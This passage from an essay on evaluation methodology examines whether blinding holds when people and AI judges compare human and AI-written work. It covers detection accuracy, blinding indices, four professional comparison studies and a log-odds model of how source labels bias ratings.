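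Who commissions a study can also affect who agrees to take part. The researchers had trouble recruiting writers because some did not want to work with people who study AI. The 28 who accepted may have been less hostile to AI than their profession as a whole. If so, having a stake in the outcome might have had a stronger effect on the verdicts of a more typical group of writers.

The experiments on pay and prizes recruited crowdworkers and other members of the public, and usually offered them small sums. Professionals with reputations to protect may care less about a bonus and more about being invited back. To measure how much the commissioner influences them, researchers could give professionals the same pairs of human and AI work and tell each one, at random, that an AI developer, a professional body or a university had requested the ratings.

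## Does blinding hold when raters can recognise AI work?

Blinding works only if raters can't tell which piece AI produced. Length, layout and stock phrases often reveal this even when the source is unlabelled, resulting in de facto unblinding.

### Three doctors who recognised ChatGPT

Hannover Medical School in Germany runs a service that answers doctors' questions about drugs. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025), in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, put 70 of these questions to ChatGPT 3.5 and had three doctors compare its answers with the service's own. The researchers removed sentences such as "I am an artificial intelligence", shuffled each pair and labelled the answers A and B. The doctors still identified ChatGPT's answer in 69, 70 and 70 of the 70 cases, and they preferred the human answer in 69, 68 and 70.

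Length was an obvious clue. The median length was 186 words for ChatGPT's answers and 77 for the physicians'. About three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers had at least 122 words, and about three-quarters of the physicians' had at most 125, so a rater could have sorted roughly three-quarters of the answers correctly by word count alone. The doctors rating them did far better than that, so they must have noticed other things too, but Krichevsky and colleagues did not investigate what.

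The physicians probably deserved to win. ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller, and mistook a drug used alongside antibiotics for a sedative. But factual errors don't explain every verdict, because the most senior doctor found none in 31 of ChatGPT's 70 answers, yet preferred the physicians' answer in all 70 comparisons. In those 31 cases, the physicians may have been more relevant or more concise, or the doctor may have recognised ChatGPT's answers and marked them down for that reason.

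Recognition didn't lower every score, however. One of the doctors identified all 70 of ChatGPT's answers and still gave their language the same median rating as the physicians'. Length doesn't determine which answers raters prefer either. In an earlier study that Krichevsky and colleagues describe, ChatGPT's answers to patients' questions were about four times as long as the physicians', and evaluators rated them higher.

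All three doctors also co-wrote the paper. Krichevsky and colleagues disclose this and defend it on the grounds that the ratings required medical expertise. But co-writing the paper gave the doctors an interest in the result. It may also have helped them recognise the chatbot answers despite the blinding, because they possibly knew from the earlier study that chatbots write longer answers.

### How well do people detect AI text?

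Most people are much worse at recognising AI work than the Hannover doctors. In *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, Ramos (2026) reviewed 30 recent studies and found that accuracy was generally close to chance. For application statements and academic writing, which professionals usually judged, average accuracy was 58%.

Some people detect AI work much better than that average. Two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. Ramos calculated margins of error from the number of raters, ignoring how many texts each one read, so a study with two raters could not count as better than chance however well they did. In another small study, people who knew they might be talking to a chatbot were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who weren't warned. Raters in a quality comparison also usually know that AI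 wrote some of the work.

Experience with AI seems to matter most in whether raters can recognise its work. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to distinguish AI-generated articles from human ones. Four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-generated, but also about half of the human ones. Five who often used it flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of the 300 articles.

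Nobody had trained them or told them which answers were right. They noticed words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic sentences, and optimistic but vague endings. They also noticed that human journalists repeat "says", while AI varies it with "notes" and "explains". Short training may be a poor substitute for this kind of familiarity. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews, cites research in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%, although the text came from the much older GPT-3.

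Skill at recognising one model doesn't always carry over to the next. One of the five experienced readers caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only five of 30 by OpenAI's o1-pro, which was new at the time. When the researchers told o1-pro to write more like a human, that reader caught none. Developers can also train away the signs of AI writing, as with the fine-tuned fiction that detection software missed. An evaluator therefore has to check whether blinding works with the actual raters and texts.

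AI judges are harder to blind than most people. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human texts. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the developer of 98% of texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. According to the models, GPT hedges its claims and drops the comma before "and" in lists, Claude puts spaces around its dashes, and Gemini piles up adjectives.

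In those tests, the researchers asked the models to identify the source. A model asked only to score quality may not use its ability to recognise the source. But some AI judges reacted strongly to source labels in Haverals and Martin's experiments, and a judge that recognises the source without a label could react the same way.

### Clinicians who could not tell

Specialists can fail to recognise AI work in their own field. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) had 43 licensed mental-health clinicians rate replies to readers' letters in a Swedish newspaper. Each letter had two replies, one from the newspaper's experts and one from GPT-4. In the Hannover study, ChatGPT had received only the question. These researchers gave the model 20 earlier columns to draw on, told it to imitate their style, and edited out signs of AI writing such as bullet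 points.

The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, which is no better than chance. They rated the AI's advice as good or better, but they also gave much higher ratings to whatever they believed an expert had written:

| Rating (1–5) | AI wrote it | Expert wrote it | Rater believed AI wrote it | Rater believed an expert wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
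| Emotional empathy | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |

Overall, 93.55% preferred the advice they believed came from an expert, whoever had actually written it.

The AI's lead in emotional empathy was statistically significant, but its lead in scientific quality could be due to chance. The study was smaller than planned and used only six letters, and one columnist wrote most of the expert replies. Its results are better evidence of how these clinicians formed their judgements than of whether AI gives better advice than psychologists in general.

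### Does belief raise the rating, or liking produce the belief?

The 93.55% figure may be strong evidence of bias. Clinicians who suspected that a machine had written a reply may have marked it down, as readers in other experiments did when they saw a label. But clinicians may instead have first judged a reply warm and sensible and then concluded that a professional must have written it, in which case the belief did not distort the rating.

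*Beauty Is Human* examines this link in a much larger group. More than 11,000 readers of a blog judged whether a human had made each of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and then named their favourite. Readers were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after accounting for how human the picture looked to everyone and how often each reader answered "human". The figure was almost the same for AI-made and human-made favourites, so readers were not simply recognising good human art.

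Some results favour the first reading. The link was stronger among people with the lowest opinion of AI art (24.8 points) than among those with the highest (16.6 points), as one would expect if believing AI made a picture makes people enjoy it less. In a separate experiment with poems, readers who saw a human poet's name rated the poems 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than readers who saw an AI label. Among readers who saw no label, poems they believed were human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they believed were AI-written. If such beliefs affect ratings as much as labels do, they could account for most of that gap.

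The second reading explains why the link remained substantial even among people who admired AI art. It also fits the poem experiment, where readers rated each poem before guessing its source, though they may already have suspected a source when they gave the rating. Alternatively, a sense that the artist intended something could raise both judgements, or people could want their two answers to agree. Researchers need to change either the belief or the liking, and hold the other constant, to find out which one causes the other.

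Clinicians' beliefs about the source of the advice can explain less than half of the AI's 0.40-point lead over experts in emotional empathy. Because 45% of their guesses were right and 55% were wrong, clinicians attributed the AI's advice to an expert 10 percentage points more often than they did the experts' own advice. Even if belief caused the entire 1.70-point gap in emotional empathy between advice they thought was an expert's and advice they thought was an AI's, it would have given the AI an advantage of only 0.17 points (10% of 1.70). A strong reaction to the believed source distorts a comparison very little if raters are wrong about the source as often as they are right.

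Excluding raters who guessed correctly can bias a comparison instead of repairing it if their preferences shaped their guesses, rather than the reverse. Suppose 100 raters compare a human text with an AI text, and 70 prefer the human one on merit. If all 100 assume that the text they prefer is human, those 70 guess correctly, and excluding them leaves only the 30 who prefer the AI text.

### Measuring whether blinding held

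Most medical trials never check whether blinding held, but researchers can do so by asking people which treatment they think they or their patients received. Bang's blinding index, named after the biostatistician Heejung Bang, summarises the answers separately for each group. In a comparison of human and AI work, it would be calculated once for each source:

*blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all raters, including those who answer "don't know"*

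Suppose 100 raters read an AI text. If 60 say that AI wrote it, 20 say that a human did and 20 are unsure, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.40. This could happen if 40 raters recognised the text, 40 guessed at random and were right half the time, and 20 declined to guess.

| Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Index | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | Everyone identifies the source |
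| 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 | Correct guesses outnumber wrong ones |
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | Guesses are no better than chance |
| 20 | 60 | 20 | −0.40 | Most raters name the wrong source |
| 15 | 0 | 85 | 0.15 | Few raters guess, but all who do are right |

If raters consistently mistake AI text for human text, the index is negative, but any bonus for human work goes to the AI, so a negative index doesn't mean that blinding worked especially well. On this index, the three Hannover doctors scored 0.97, 1.00 and 1.00 for ChatGPT's answers. The Swedish clinicians' guesses averaged −0.10 across both sources.

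Researchers often treat blinding index values between −0.2 and 0.2 as good blinding. Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, call such limits ad hoc and recommend looking at the margin of error. Even with 100 raters split evenly between right and wrong guesses, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.20 to 0.20, so a panel of ten could not show that blinding had held.

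The last row of the table shows another weakness of the index. Its value of 0.15 falls within the usual limits, even though everyone who guessed was right. The number of "don't know" answers can also depend on how someone asks the question. In one heart trial, 29% of patients at one hospital gave this answer, compared with 72% at another (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024, *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*).

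Petroff and colleagues also warn against reading the index for one group alone. In an acupuncture trial, 75% of patients who received the real treatment thought it was real, but so did 80% of those who received a sham. The index was 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, which looks like a failure of blinding even though patients could not tell the treatments apart. Petroff and colleagues instead subtract the second percentage from the first, which gives −0.05. Raters who suspect AI everywhere would likewise produce a high index for AI text and a negative one for human text.

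Neither measure shows why raters guessed correctly. In the imaginary comparison where 70 of 100 raters preferred the human text and therefore assumed it was human, the index is (70 − 30)/100, again 0.40, even though nobody recognised anything about AI writing. When raters guess the source after rating, a high index may mean that the style revealed the source, or only that one side's work was better. Asking them to guess before rating avoids this problem but makes them think about the source while they judge.

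Blinding has held in some professional comparisons. In a trial by He, Kwan and colleagues (2023), *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists reviewed heart measurements made from ultrasound scans by either AI or a sonographer, a specialist who performs such scans. For the AI's measurements, they guessed the source correctly 557 times and wrongly 427 times, and were unsure 756 times. The blinding index, which is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones, was 0.07 for the AI's measurements and 0.09 for the sonographers'. An outline of a heart chamber leaves much less room for a recognisable style than a page of prose.

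### What the remedies remove

Russell and colleagues tried to match length by giving the AI a target for each article, but the experienced readers still recognised nearly all the AI articles. Matching length removes one clue, but it may also remove part of the quality. The Hannover doctors' definition of quality included both covering every critical point and leaving out irrelevant detail. Cutting ChatGPT's answers to 77 words would mean choosing which points to keep, and a good editor could improve the answers in the process. Padding the physicians' answers would make them less concise. Setting a word limit in advance avoids the editing, but raters then can't see how much each side would have chosen to say.

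A common format has similar drawbacks. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026) describes a comparison of research ideas from four sources. The researchers converted every idea into a title, a motivation of 259 to 330 words and a method of 449 to 866 words, and required every method to include equations. They also deleted one system's notes about design choices it had not settled, because no other source had such notes and they could lower that system's scores. A scientist choosing a project would want to know about those choices.

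He and colleagues also gave up one of the AI's advantages to keep their cardiologists blind. Guidelines recommend measuring the heart over several beats, which people rarely have time to do. The AI could measure every beat, but the researchers showed only one, as is ordinary practice at many clinics, which made its work look like a sonographer's. Clear headings and tables pose the same problem, because they can reveal that AI wrote a report but may also help a client find the answer.

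A stronger form of blinding is to rewrite everything in one style. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) gives instructions for rewriting sentences from peer reviews so that readers can't tell whether a human or an AI wrote them. The rewriting removes first-person phrases, emphatic adjectives and words that express doubt. A stricter version also removes advice, so a request to add certain experiments becomes "Ablation experiments are absent from the paper." (An ablation removes part of a system to see what it contributes.) The paper's author no longer learns how serious the reviewer thinks the problem is, or what to do about it. The rewriting would therefore remove much of what a test of the reviews' usefulness was meant to measure.

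Rewriting doesn't reliably hide the source either. The experienced readers in Russell and colleagues' study were just as accurate after an AI had paraphrased the AI articles. Using AI to rewrite the human work as well would make the styles more similar, but it could also correct a human writer's mistakes or flatten a distinctive voice.

The ideas in a text can reveal its source even when the wording doesn't. For *IdeaLens*, Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) had people write 50 stories in their own words from outlines of AI-generated stories. A detector based on wording flagged 8% of them as AI, while one based on ideas flagged 68%. Desai and colleagues tested the reverse case, in which AI had written or reworded texts based on human ideas. Claude Fable 5.2 still attributed the ideas to a human 99% of the time, and it recognised AI ideas in 89% of the texts that were entirely AI-generated.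 Human raters may not be as good at this, but an AI judge could often tell human work from AI work even after someone had rewritten all of it in one style, so hiding the source from such a judge would require changing the ideas.

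## What do blinded comparisons with professionals show?

Four blinded studies from 2025 and 2026 compared AI work with professionals' work in office tasks, law teaching, peer review and written therapy. The judges usually preferred the AI's work in law teaching and peer review, rated the two about equally in therapy, and slightly preferred the human work in office tasks, where the AI models were among the oldest tested. The studies differ widely in how much effort went into the human work and how well the blinding worked.

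### Four results

GDPval, OpenAI's test of work in 44 occupations, has the longest tasks. They take an expert seven hours on average, and some take weeks. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the published results come from 220 of them. Patwardhan and colleagues had each AI model attempt every one of those 220 tasks three times and had three professionals grade each attempt against the human deliverable, for 1,980 comparisons per model. Graders also had to explain their rankings.

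Claude Opus 4.1's leading score of 47.6% includes ties, so graders strictly preferred the human deliverable in 52.4% of comparisons. The paper also reports that models matched or beat the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is hard to reconcile with 47.6% unless that figure counts tasks rather than individual gradings. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones tested, so these scores are out of date. A later GDPval score is comparable with them only if professionals graded it too, since OpenAI also offers an automated grader.

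In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 contract law professors answered the kind of questions that first-year students bring to office hours. Each professor answered ten of the 40 questions, all written by colleagues. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered all 40, and NotebookLM could consult the course textbook. The professors then made 2,918 choices between two unlabelled answers, picking the one they would rather give a student, with no ties allowed. The AI systems won 75.33% of their comparisons with human answers.

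*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared 134 reviews by paid academics with Claude Opus 4.8's reviews of the same 124 draft papers. Three former journal editors each judged ten randomly chosen pairs. They picked the AI review 26 times out of 30, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). Another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged all 134 pairs and picked the AI review in nearly every one.

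Clinicians rated AI and therapist replies to patients almost equally in a preregistered experiment reported in Lamm (2026), *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists*. The 54 clinicians, mostly psychologists and doctors from Denmark and Sweden, rated replies to five invented messages from patients in an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy. A Danish therapist wrote one reply to each message, and Llama 3.1 70B, an older model that a hospital can run on its own computers, wrote the other. Overall quality averaged 4.00 out of 5 for the AI and 3.96 for the therapists. The AI's only clear lead was in empathy, at 4.31 against 4.08. The study used only five patient messages, so a different set could have given a different result.

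### How good was the human work?

The organisers asked the law professors to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid looking anything up. Those limits are realistic for office hours, but the comparison doesn't show what a professor could write with an hour and a library. The professors marked only 14 of their 153 answers as outside their course or needing research, and removing those answers barely changed the result, so unfamiliar topics don't explain it.

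Individual professors also varied widely, winning between 3% and 51% of their comparisons with the AI systems. The best did about as well as the AI, so whether AI "beats law professors" depends on whether it is compared with a typical professor or the best one available. The 16 participants came from a group of 60 professors who had taught from the same textbook, and they were more likely than the rest to work at a top-ranked law school.

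King and Worthington had a stronger baseline. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics feedback on papers before journal submission. Specialists choose the reviewers, who are paid well and must read the whole paper and write at least one and a half to two pages. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated their review as high or very high quality. The AI's win is therefore hard to attribute to reviewers being unpaid and overworked.

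AI doesn't always beat a weaker baseline, however. King and Worthington cite two other comparisons from 2026 that used ordinary journal reviews. In one, human reviewers of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two blinded editors at a cardiology journal rated reviews by three AI models above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

The therapists could spend up to 30 minutes on a reply and typically took 18. They wrote in Danish and a translator put their replies into English, whereas the AI wrote in English. The translator tried to keep the original quirks and errors, but the tone may have suffered. In GDPval, the human side may have had an advantage, because the professional who made the deliverable had also written the request and so knew what the job called for even where the request was vague. Other experts reviewed each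 task about five times, which should have removed the worst gaps in the requests.

### Could the judges recognise the AI's work?

In GDPval, formatting faults could reveal which files came from the AI. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. After Patwardhan and colleagues prompted the model to inspect its own files, the black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with serious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients would object to those faults from anyone, so much of the gain probably reflects better work. But the files also became harder to recognise as a machine's, and the test can't separate the two effects.

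The models' relative performance also varied with file type. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, so a different mix of tasks could have changed their order. File type may not be the cause, because the text tasks tended to come from different occupations than the others.

The law professors knew that AI had written some of the answers. The organisers tidied the typography and warned them that praise such as "This is a great question!" didn't mean an answer came from AI, since many of their colleagues had written it too. Nobody asked the professors to guess the source. If some recognised the AI and wanted to defend their profession, they would have chosen the human answer, and the AI's 75% would be too low. Recognition could have inflated the figure only if the professors wanted the AI to win.

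*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that King and Worthington's editors did not know an AI model had written one review in each pair. They therefore had less reason to look for signs of AI. Keeping editors unaware that AI is involved blinds them better than only hiding the labels, because people are worse at detecting AI text when nobody has warned them about it. By 2026, though, an experienced editor may suspect AI without a warning.

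Lamm asked the clinicians to guess whether a human or an AI wrote each reply. They correctly identified 78.6% of the human replies and 62.7% of the AI replies. Lamm suggests that the human replies were easier to identify because their style was uneven and informal, whereas polished prose could come from either an AI or a good therapist. But the clinicians also leaned towards answering "human", which they did 58% of the time. Petroff and colleagues' index accounts for this tendency. The clinicians attributed 62.7% of AI replies and 21.4% of human replies to AI, and the gap of 41 percentage points means that the blinding partly failed.

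This could have slightly reduced the AI's lead. The label changed psychiatrists' ratings of clinical summaries by 0.41 points. Suppose these clinicians added the same amount to any reply they thought a person had written. Human replies would have received this bonus 41 percentage points more often than AI replies, giving them an average advantage of 0.17 points. Without it, the AI would have led by about 0.21 points in overall quality instead of 0.04. It is unknown whether these clinicians reacted to the source at all.

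### Whose interests were involved?

None of the four studies counted judges' ratings of their own work. The four therapists who wrote the human replies also took part as raters, but Lamm excluded their ratings of their own replies and of the AI replies to the same messages. The law professors never judged their own answers.

The professors appear to be co-authors of the paper. Besides five Stanford researchers, it lists 16 authors from 14 other law schools, which matches the number of professors and schools in the experiment. Three of those 16, Ian Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone, also wrote the textbook that NotebookLM consulted. Co-authors benefit from a striking result, and AI beating professors is more striking than the reverse.

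That interest is unlikely to explain a 75% win rate. The professors' professional interest favoured the human answers, and any wish for the AI to win would have had to be widespread, since all 16 preferred its answers overall. Even the judge least favourable to the AI chose it in 56% of comparisons with a human answer. The textbook's authors may have hoped to see it help, but NotebookLM did no better than plain Gemini.

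King directs the Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, and both researchers disclosed their role in creating and operating it. They have an interest in showing that its human reviews are good. A win for the AI makes the service look less necessary, so this interest doesn't explain their result.

OpenAI ran GDPval and paid its experts well. Lamm's clinicians were unpaid, and a Danish foundation, a regional government and a university fund financed the study but had no part in the research. However, many of the clinicians heard about the study through the researchers' contacts and may have shared the researchers' interest in digital therapy. Lamm didn't measure the clinicians' attitudes to AI.

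### How much did the judges agree?

Two GDPval experts who graded the same comparison agreed 71% of the time. If there are no ties and experts make mistakes independently, each expert is right about 82% of the time, by the same calculation used earlier for NeurIPS co-authors. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, so under the same assumptions it would be right about 75% of the time. Random mistakes pull a win rate towards 50%, so the automated grader would tend to understate the lead of whichever side was better.

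Salinas and colleagues use agreement to argue that the law professors shared a professional standard and did not just follow private tastes. If *K* judges saw a pair of answers and *c* of them chose the AI's, the researchers calculated:

*observed agreement = 1 − 2c(K − c) ÷ [K(K − 1)]*

*lower bound = |1 − 2c ÷ K|*

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of judges who made the same choice. It was usually well above the lower bound, which the researchers take as a sign that the judges share a standard. But both numbers depend only on *K* and *c*, and observed agreement can never fall below the lower bound. If ten judges choose by coin toss and split five to five, observed agreement is 44% and the lower bound is zero, so the excess can appear even when judges have no standard.

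A more useful benchmark is how often two judges would agree if they chose at random but favoured the AI as often as these professors did. Gemini won 75.9% of its comparisons with human answers, so two such judges would agree about 63% of the time (0.759² + 0.241²). The professors agreed clearly more often than that on policy questions, about 77% of the time, but only 65% to 68% of the time on the other types of question. The professors' own win rates are better evidence of a shared standard. They ranged from 3% to 51%, and judges who chose at random would have given all their colleagues similar scores.

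### Did style decide the result?

Salinas and colleagues told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, the range covering the middle half of sample answers the professors had written earlier. Length still predicted the winner better than any other feature of style they measured. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had about 1.9 times the odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. Answers with simpler wording, or with more questions and prompts to guide the student, did worse.

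The researchers then used seven features of style alone, including length, structure and confidence of tone, to predict how often the AI systems would win. The AI systems won more often than predicted, especially where the predicted rate was lowest, so those seven features don't explain their whole lead.

That doesn't prove the rest came from better law, because judges may also have rewarded word choice and smooth phrasing, which weren't among the features. The test could also overstate the effect of style. If AI answers were longer because they covered more of the relevant law, the analysis would attribute some of the effect of that coverage to length.

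King and Worthington addressed the same problem by changing the texts. According to Turner, the AI reviews kept their advantage among pairs of similar length and after the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. These checks mainly guard against an AI judge's bias toward AI prose, a particular risk in this study because an AI model did most of the judging.

### Can an AI judge replace the professionals?

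GPT-5.5 judged each pair of peer reviews twice, with the order reversed the second time, and a review won only if the model chose it both times. The AI review won in 132 of the 134 pairs, and the human review won in none. In the other two pairs, the model's choice changed with the order. EconoTimes points out that the paper's main figure seems to show 134 wins instead of 132.

The editors also clearly preferred the AI reviews, but they chose the human review in four of their 30 judgements. That would be very unlikely if they favoured AI reviews as consistently as GPT-5.5 did. King and Worthington's range of 87% to 100% for the AI's wins therefore combines two kinds of judge, with the editors' result at the bottom, and only GPT-5.5's preference was nearly unanimous. If the 30 judgements are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the editors' preference runs from about 70%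 to 95%. The true uncertainty is larger because only three people made the judgements.

Salinas and colleagues used an AI judge, Llama 4 Maverick, to test systems that the professors never saw. They first checked the judge against the professors and found that it agreed with the majority about as often as the most typical professor did. The judge then ranked a larger group of AI systems along with the human professors, putting Claude Opus 4.7 first and the professors last.

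The check provides limited evidence because the professors usually preferred the AI answer, so a judge that always chose AI would also have matched the majority in most comparisons with a human answer. Source labels affected Llama 4 Maverick the least among the models that judged Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which makes it a better choice than most, but its ranking of newer systems is still a prediction of what professors would think.

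### Was the preferred work also correct?

The three editors had not read the manuscripts, so they could tell whether a review was clear, specific and constructive, but often not whether its criticisms were true. *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (Erz, 2026) relays a related objection that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects well. GPT-5.5 also made its main choice from the reviews alone. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 later had the full manuscripts, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

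A separate audit checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts. It found the AI's claims wrong in 57 of 1,039 assessments (5.5%) and the human reviewers' claims wrong in 152 of 956 (15.9%), so the AI reviews were more accurate as well as more appealing. The audit counted a claim as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so it could miss mistakes about other research.

Erz also points out that an AI model generated the seven areas in which GPT-5.5 compared the reviews, such as methods and framing, and that few of the papers used qualitative methods. The choice of areas doesn't affect the editors' result or the overall ranking, but the shortage of qualitative papers is a good reason not to extend the result to every field.

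The law professors could flag any answer they thought would harm a student's learning. On average, they flagged 3.53% of the AI's answers and 12.06% of their colleagues'. Individual professors' answers were flagged at rates from 1% to almost 40%, so the AI systems were about as safe as the best professors and far safer than the worst. The flags are useful alongside win rates because a system could write the better answer most of the time and still sometimes be badly wrong. But they aren't independent of the win rates, because the same professors made both judgments and any bias would affect both.

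Lamm did not check safety separately. The clinicians' written comments include criticisms that barely show in the scores. Clinicians described the AI replies as polished but generic, with too much empathy and too little challenge, which could encourage patients to keep avoiding what they fear. They found the human replies messier but more concrete and personal. Only 30 of the 54 clinicians left comments, and people with complaints may be more inclined to write them. Still, two replies can get the same score for different reasons, which a therapist choosing between them would want to know.

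### What the comparisons leave out

In all four studies, professionals judged finished work that made sense on its own. GDPval supplies the context in the request and leaves out tasks that depend on unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised software or conversations with colleagues. The models did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. Lamm's clinicians judged single replies to fictional patients, whereas real therapy runs over many messages and the therapist knows the patient's history.

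People may also prefer a response that doesn't lead to a good outcome. Salinas and colleagues didn't test whether students learn more from the AI's answers, and King and Worthington didn't track what authors did with the reviews or whether their papers improved. No patients took part in Lamm's experiment.

Judging time also matters. The law professors needed about 45 seconds per comparison in a trial run, whereas GDPval's graders took more than an hour. A quick choice suits a 90-word answer that a student will read just as quickly, but it gives the judge little chance to find a hidden mistake.

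Evidence on longer work is thinner. The creative-writing studies used excerpts of up to 450 words, and the shadow evaluations covered whole research projects but had unblinded judges. GDPval comes closest to combining long tasks with blinding, but in its tasks the client never asks for changes and the professional never has to work out what the client really wants.

### The four studies side by side

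| | Patwardhan and colleagues | Salinas and colleagues | King and Worthington | Lamm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the human work? | Experienced professionals; about 7 hours per task | 16 law professors; up to 3 minutes per answer | Well-paid academic reviewers | Four therapists; about 18 minutes per reply |
| Which people judged it? | Other professionals in the same occupation | The same 16 professors | Three former journal editors | 54 clinicians, including the four therapists |
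| Did ratings of own work count? | No | No | No | No |
| Did judges guess the source? | No guesses reported | No guesses reported | Editors did not know AI was involved | Yes; right for 63% of AI and 79% of human replies |
| Who paid or had an interest? | OpenAI | No funder named; judges appear to be co-authors | Researchers help run the review service | Foundation, regional and university grants; unpaid judges |
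| What was the result? | Best AI won or tied 47.6% | AI won 75.3%; ties not allowed | AI won 26 of 30 editors' judgements | AI 4.00, human 3.96 out of 5 |

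## How far can rater bias move a capability estimate?

A simple model of how raters choose between two pieces of work shows how large a label effect must be to overturn a given result.

### The model

*log-odds that a rater prefers the AI work = quality advantage − bias*

The log-odds (the logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the AI work) are 0 if raters split evenly, positive if most prefer the AI work and negative if most prefer the human work. The quality advantage is what the log-odds would be among unbiased raters. The bias is how far true labels shift the log-odds towards the human work, so it is subtracted from the quality advantage. When the labels are swapped, the bias helps the AI and is added instead.

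The lay readers in Haverals and Martin's experiment chose the AI passage 47.8% of the time under true labels and 61.5% under swapped labels:

*true labels: ln(0.478 ÷ 0.522) = −0.09*

*swapped labels: ln(0.615 ÷ 0.385) = 0.47*

The two values differ by 0.56, which includes the bias twice, so the bias is 0.28.

Halving the difference assumes that true and swapped labels have equal and opposite effects, which is approximately true here. The unlabelled group's 55.3% corresponds to log-odds of 0.21, so true labels lowered the log-odds by 0.30 and swapped labels raised them by 0.26. The margin of error matters more, because Haverals and Martin's 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 1.46 to 2.11, puts the bias between 0.19 and 0.37.

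### Clear leads and near ties

The AI systems that beat the law professors had a blind win rate of 75.3%, or log-odds of 1.12. If the professors had seen true labels and reacted like the Queneau readers, the log-odds would have fallen by 0.28 to 0.84, a win rate of about 70%. For an AI with a blind win rate of 52%, the same drop would lower the log-odds from 0.08 to −0.20 and the win rate to about 45%, so the AI would narrowly lose the comparison.

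A bias of 0.28 reverses any blind win rate between 50% and 57%. Reversing a win rate of 75.3% would take a bias four times as large. The AI judges in Haverals and Martin's experiment had a bias of about 0.72, enough to reverse a blind win rate of up to 67%.

In the log-odds model, labels change fewer votes when one piece is clearly better, but real raters may not behave that way. Some might always choose the work labeled human, while the rest ignore labels. The gap between 47.8% and 61.5% would then mean that 13.7% of raters always follow the label, and the AI's win rate among the others would be 47.8 ÷ 86.3, or 55.4%. The log-odds model implies a blind win rate of 54.7%. The blind group's actual rate was 55.3%, with a margin of error of about three points either way, so the data can't show which model is right.

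| AI's blind win rate | Readers' bias (0.28) | AI judges' bias (0.72) | 13.7% always choose the human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 45% | 35% | 45% |
| 75.3% | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| 90% | 87% | 81% | 78% |

The two models of the readers' bias give the same answer for a near tie but differ for a clear lead. The second model assumes that some raters always follow the label, so the AI can never win more than 86.3% of labelled comparisons, however good its work is. The lipogram result is only weak evidence against this model, because so few people judged that exercise.

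### Why 0.28 is not a correction factor

The bias of 0.28 comes from lay readers who matched short literary passages to a style. It illustrates how far a moderate bias can move an estimate, but evaluators can't correct a labelled comparison of audits or legal advice by adding it back, because professionals may react to the labels more or less strongly than these readers, or even favour the AI.

The value may not hold even within the same experiment. On individual exercises, swapping the labels changed the AI passage's share of readers' votes by between −20 and +33 percentage points. But each exercise had so few readers that chance alone could often produce swings of up to 25 points, so it is unclear how much the bias itself varied.

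The bias may also depend on what raters are judging. Haverals and Martin compared the reasons AI judges gave for their choices under true and swapped labels. When a judge discussed vocabulary, spelling or rule-following both times, it switched to arguing for the other text in about 30% of cases. For clarity, it switched in 9%. If people behave similarly, a comparison based mainly on clarity would have a smaller bias than one based on style. This is untested, because the researchers didn't ask their human readers for reasons.

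### What the direction of the bias can show

An evaluator may know the direction of a bias without knowing its size. If labels bias raters toward the human work and they still prefer the AI's, the AI's true advantage is probably at least as large as it looks. In the model, the AI's quality advantage equals the observed log-odds plus the bias toward human work, so a positive bias means the advantage is larger than the observed log-odds.

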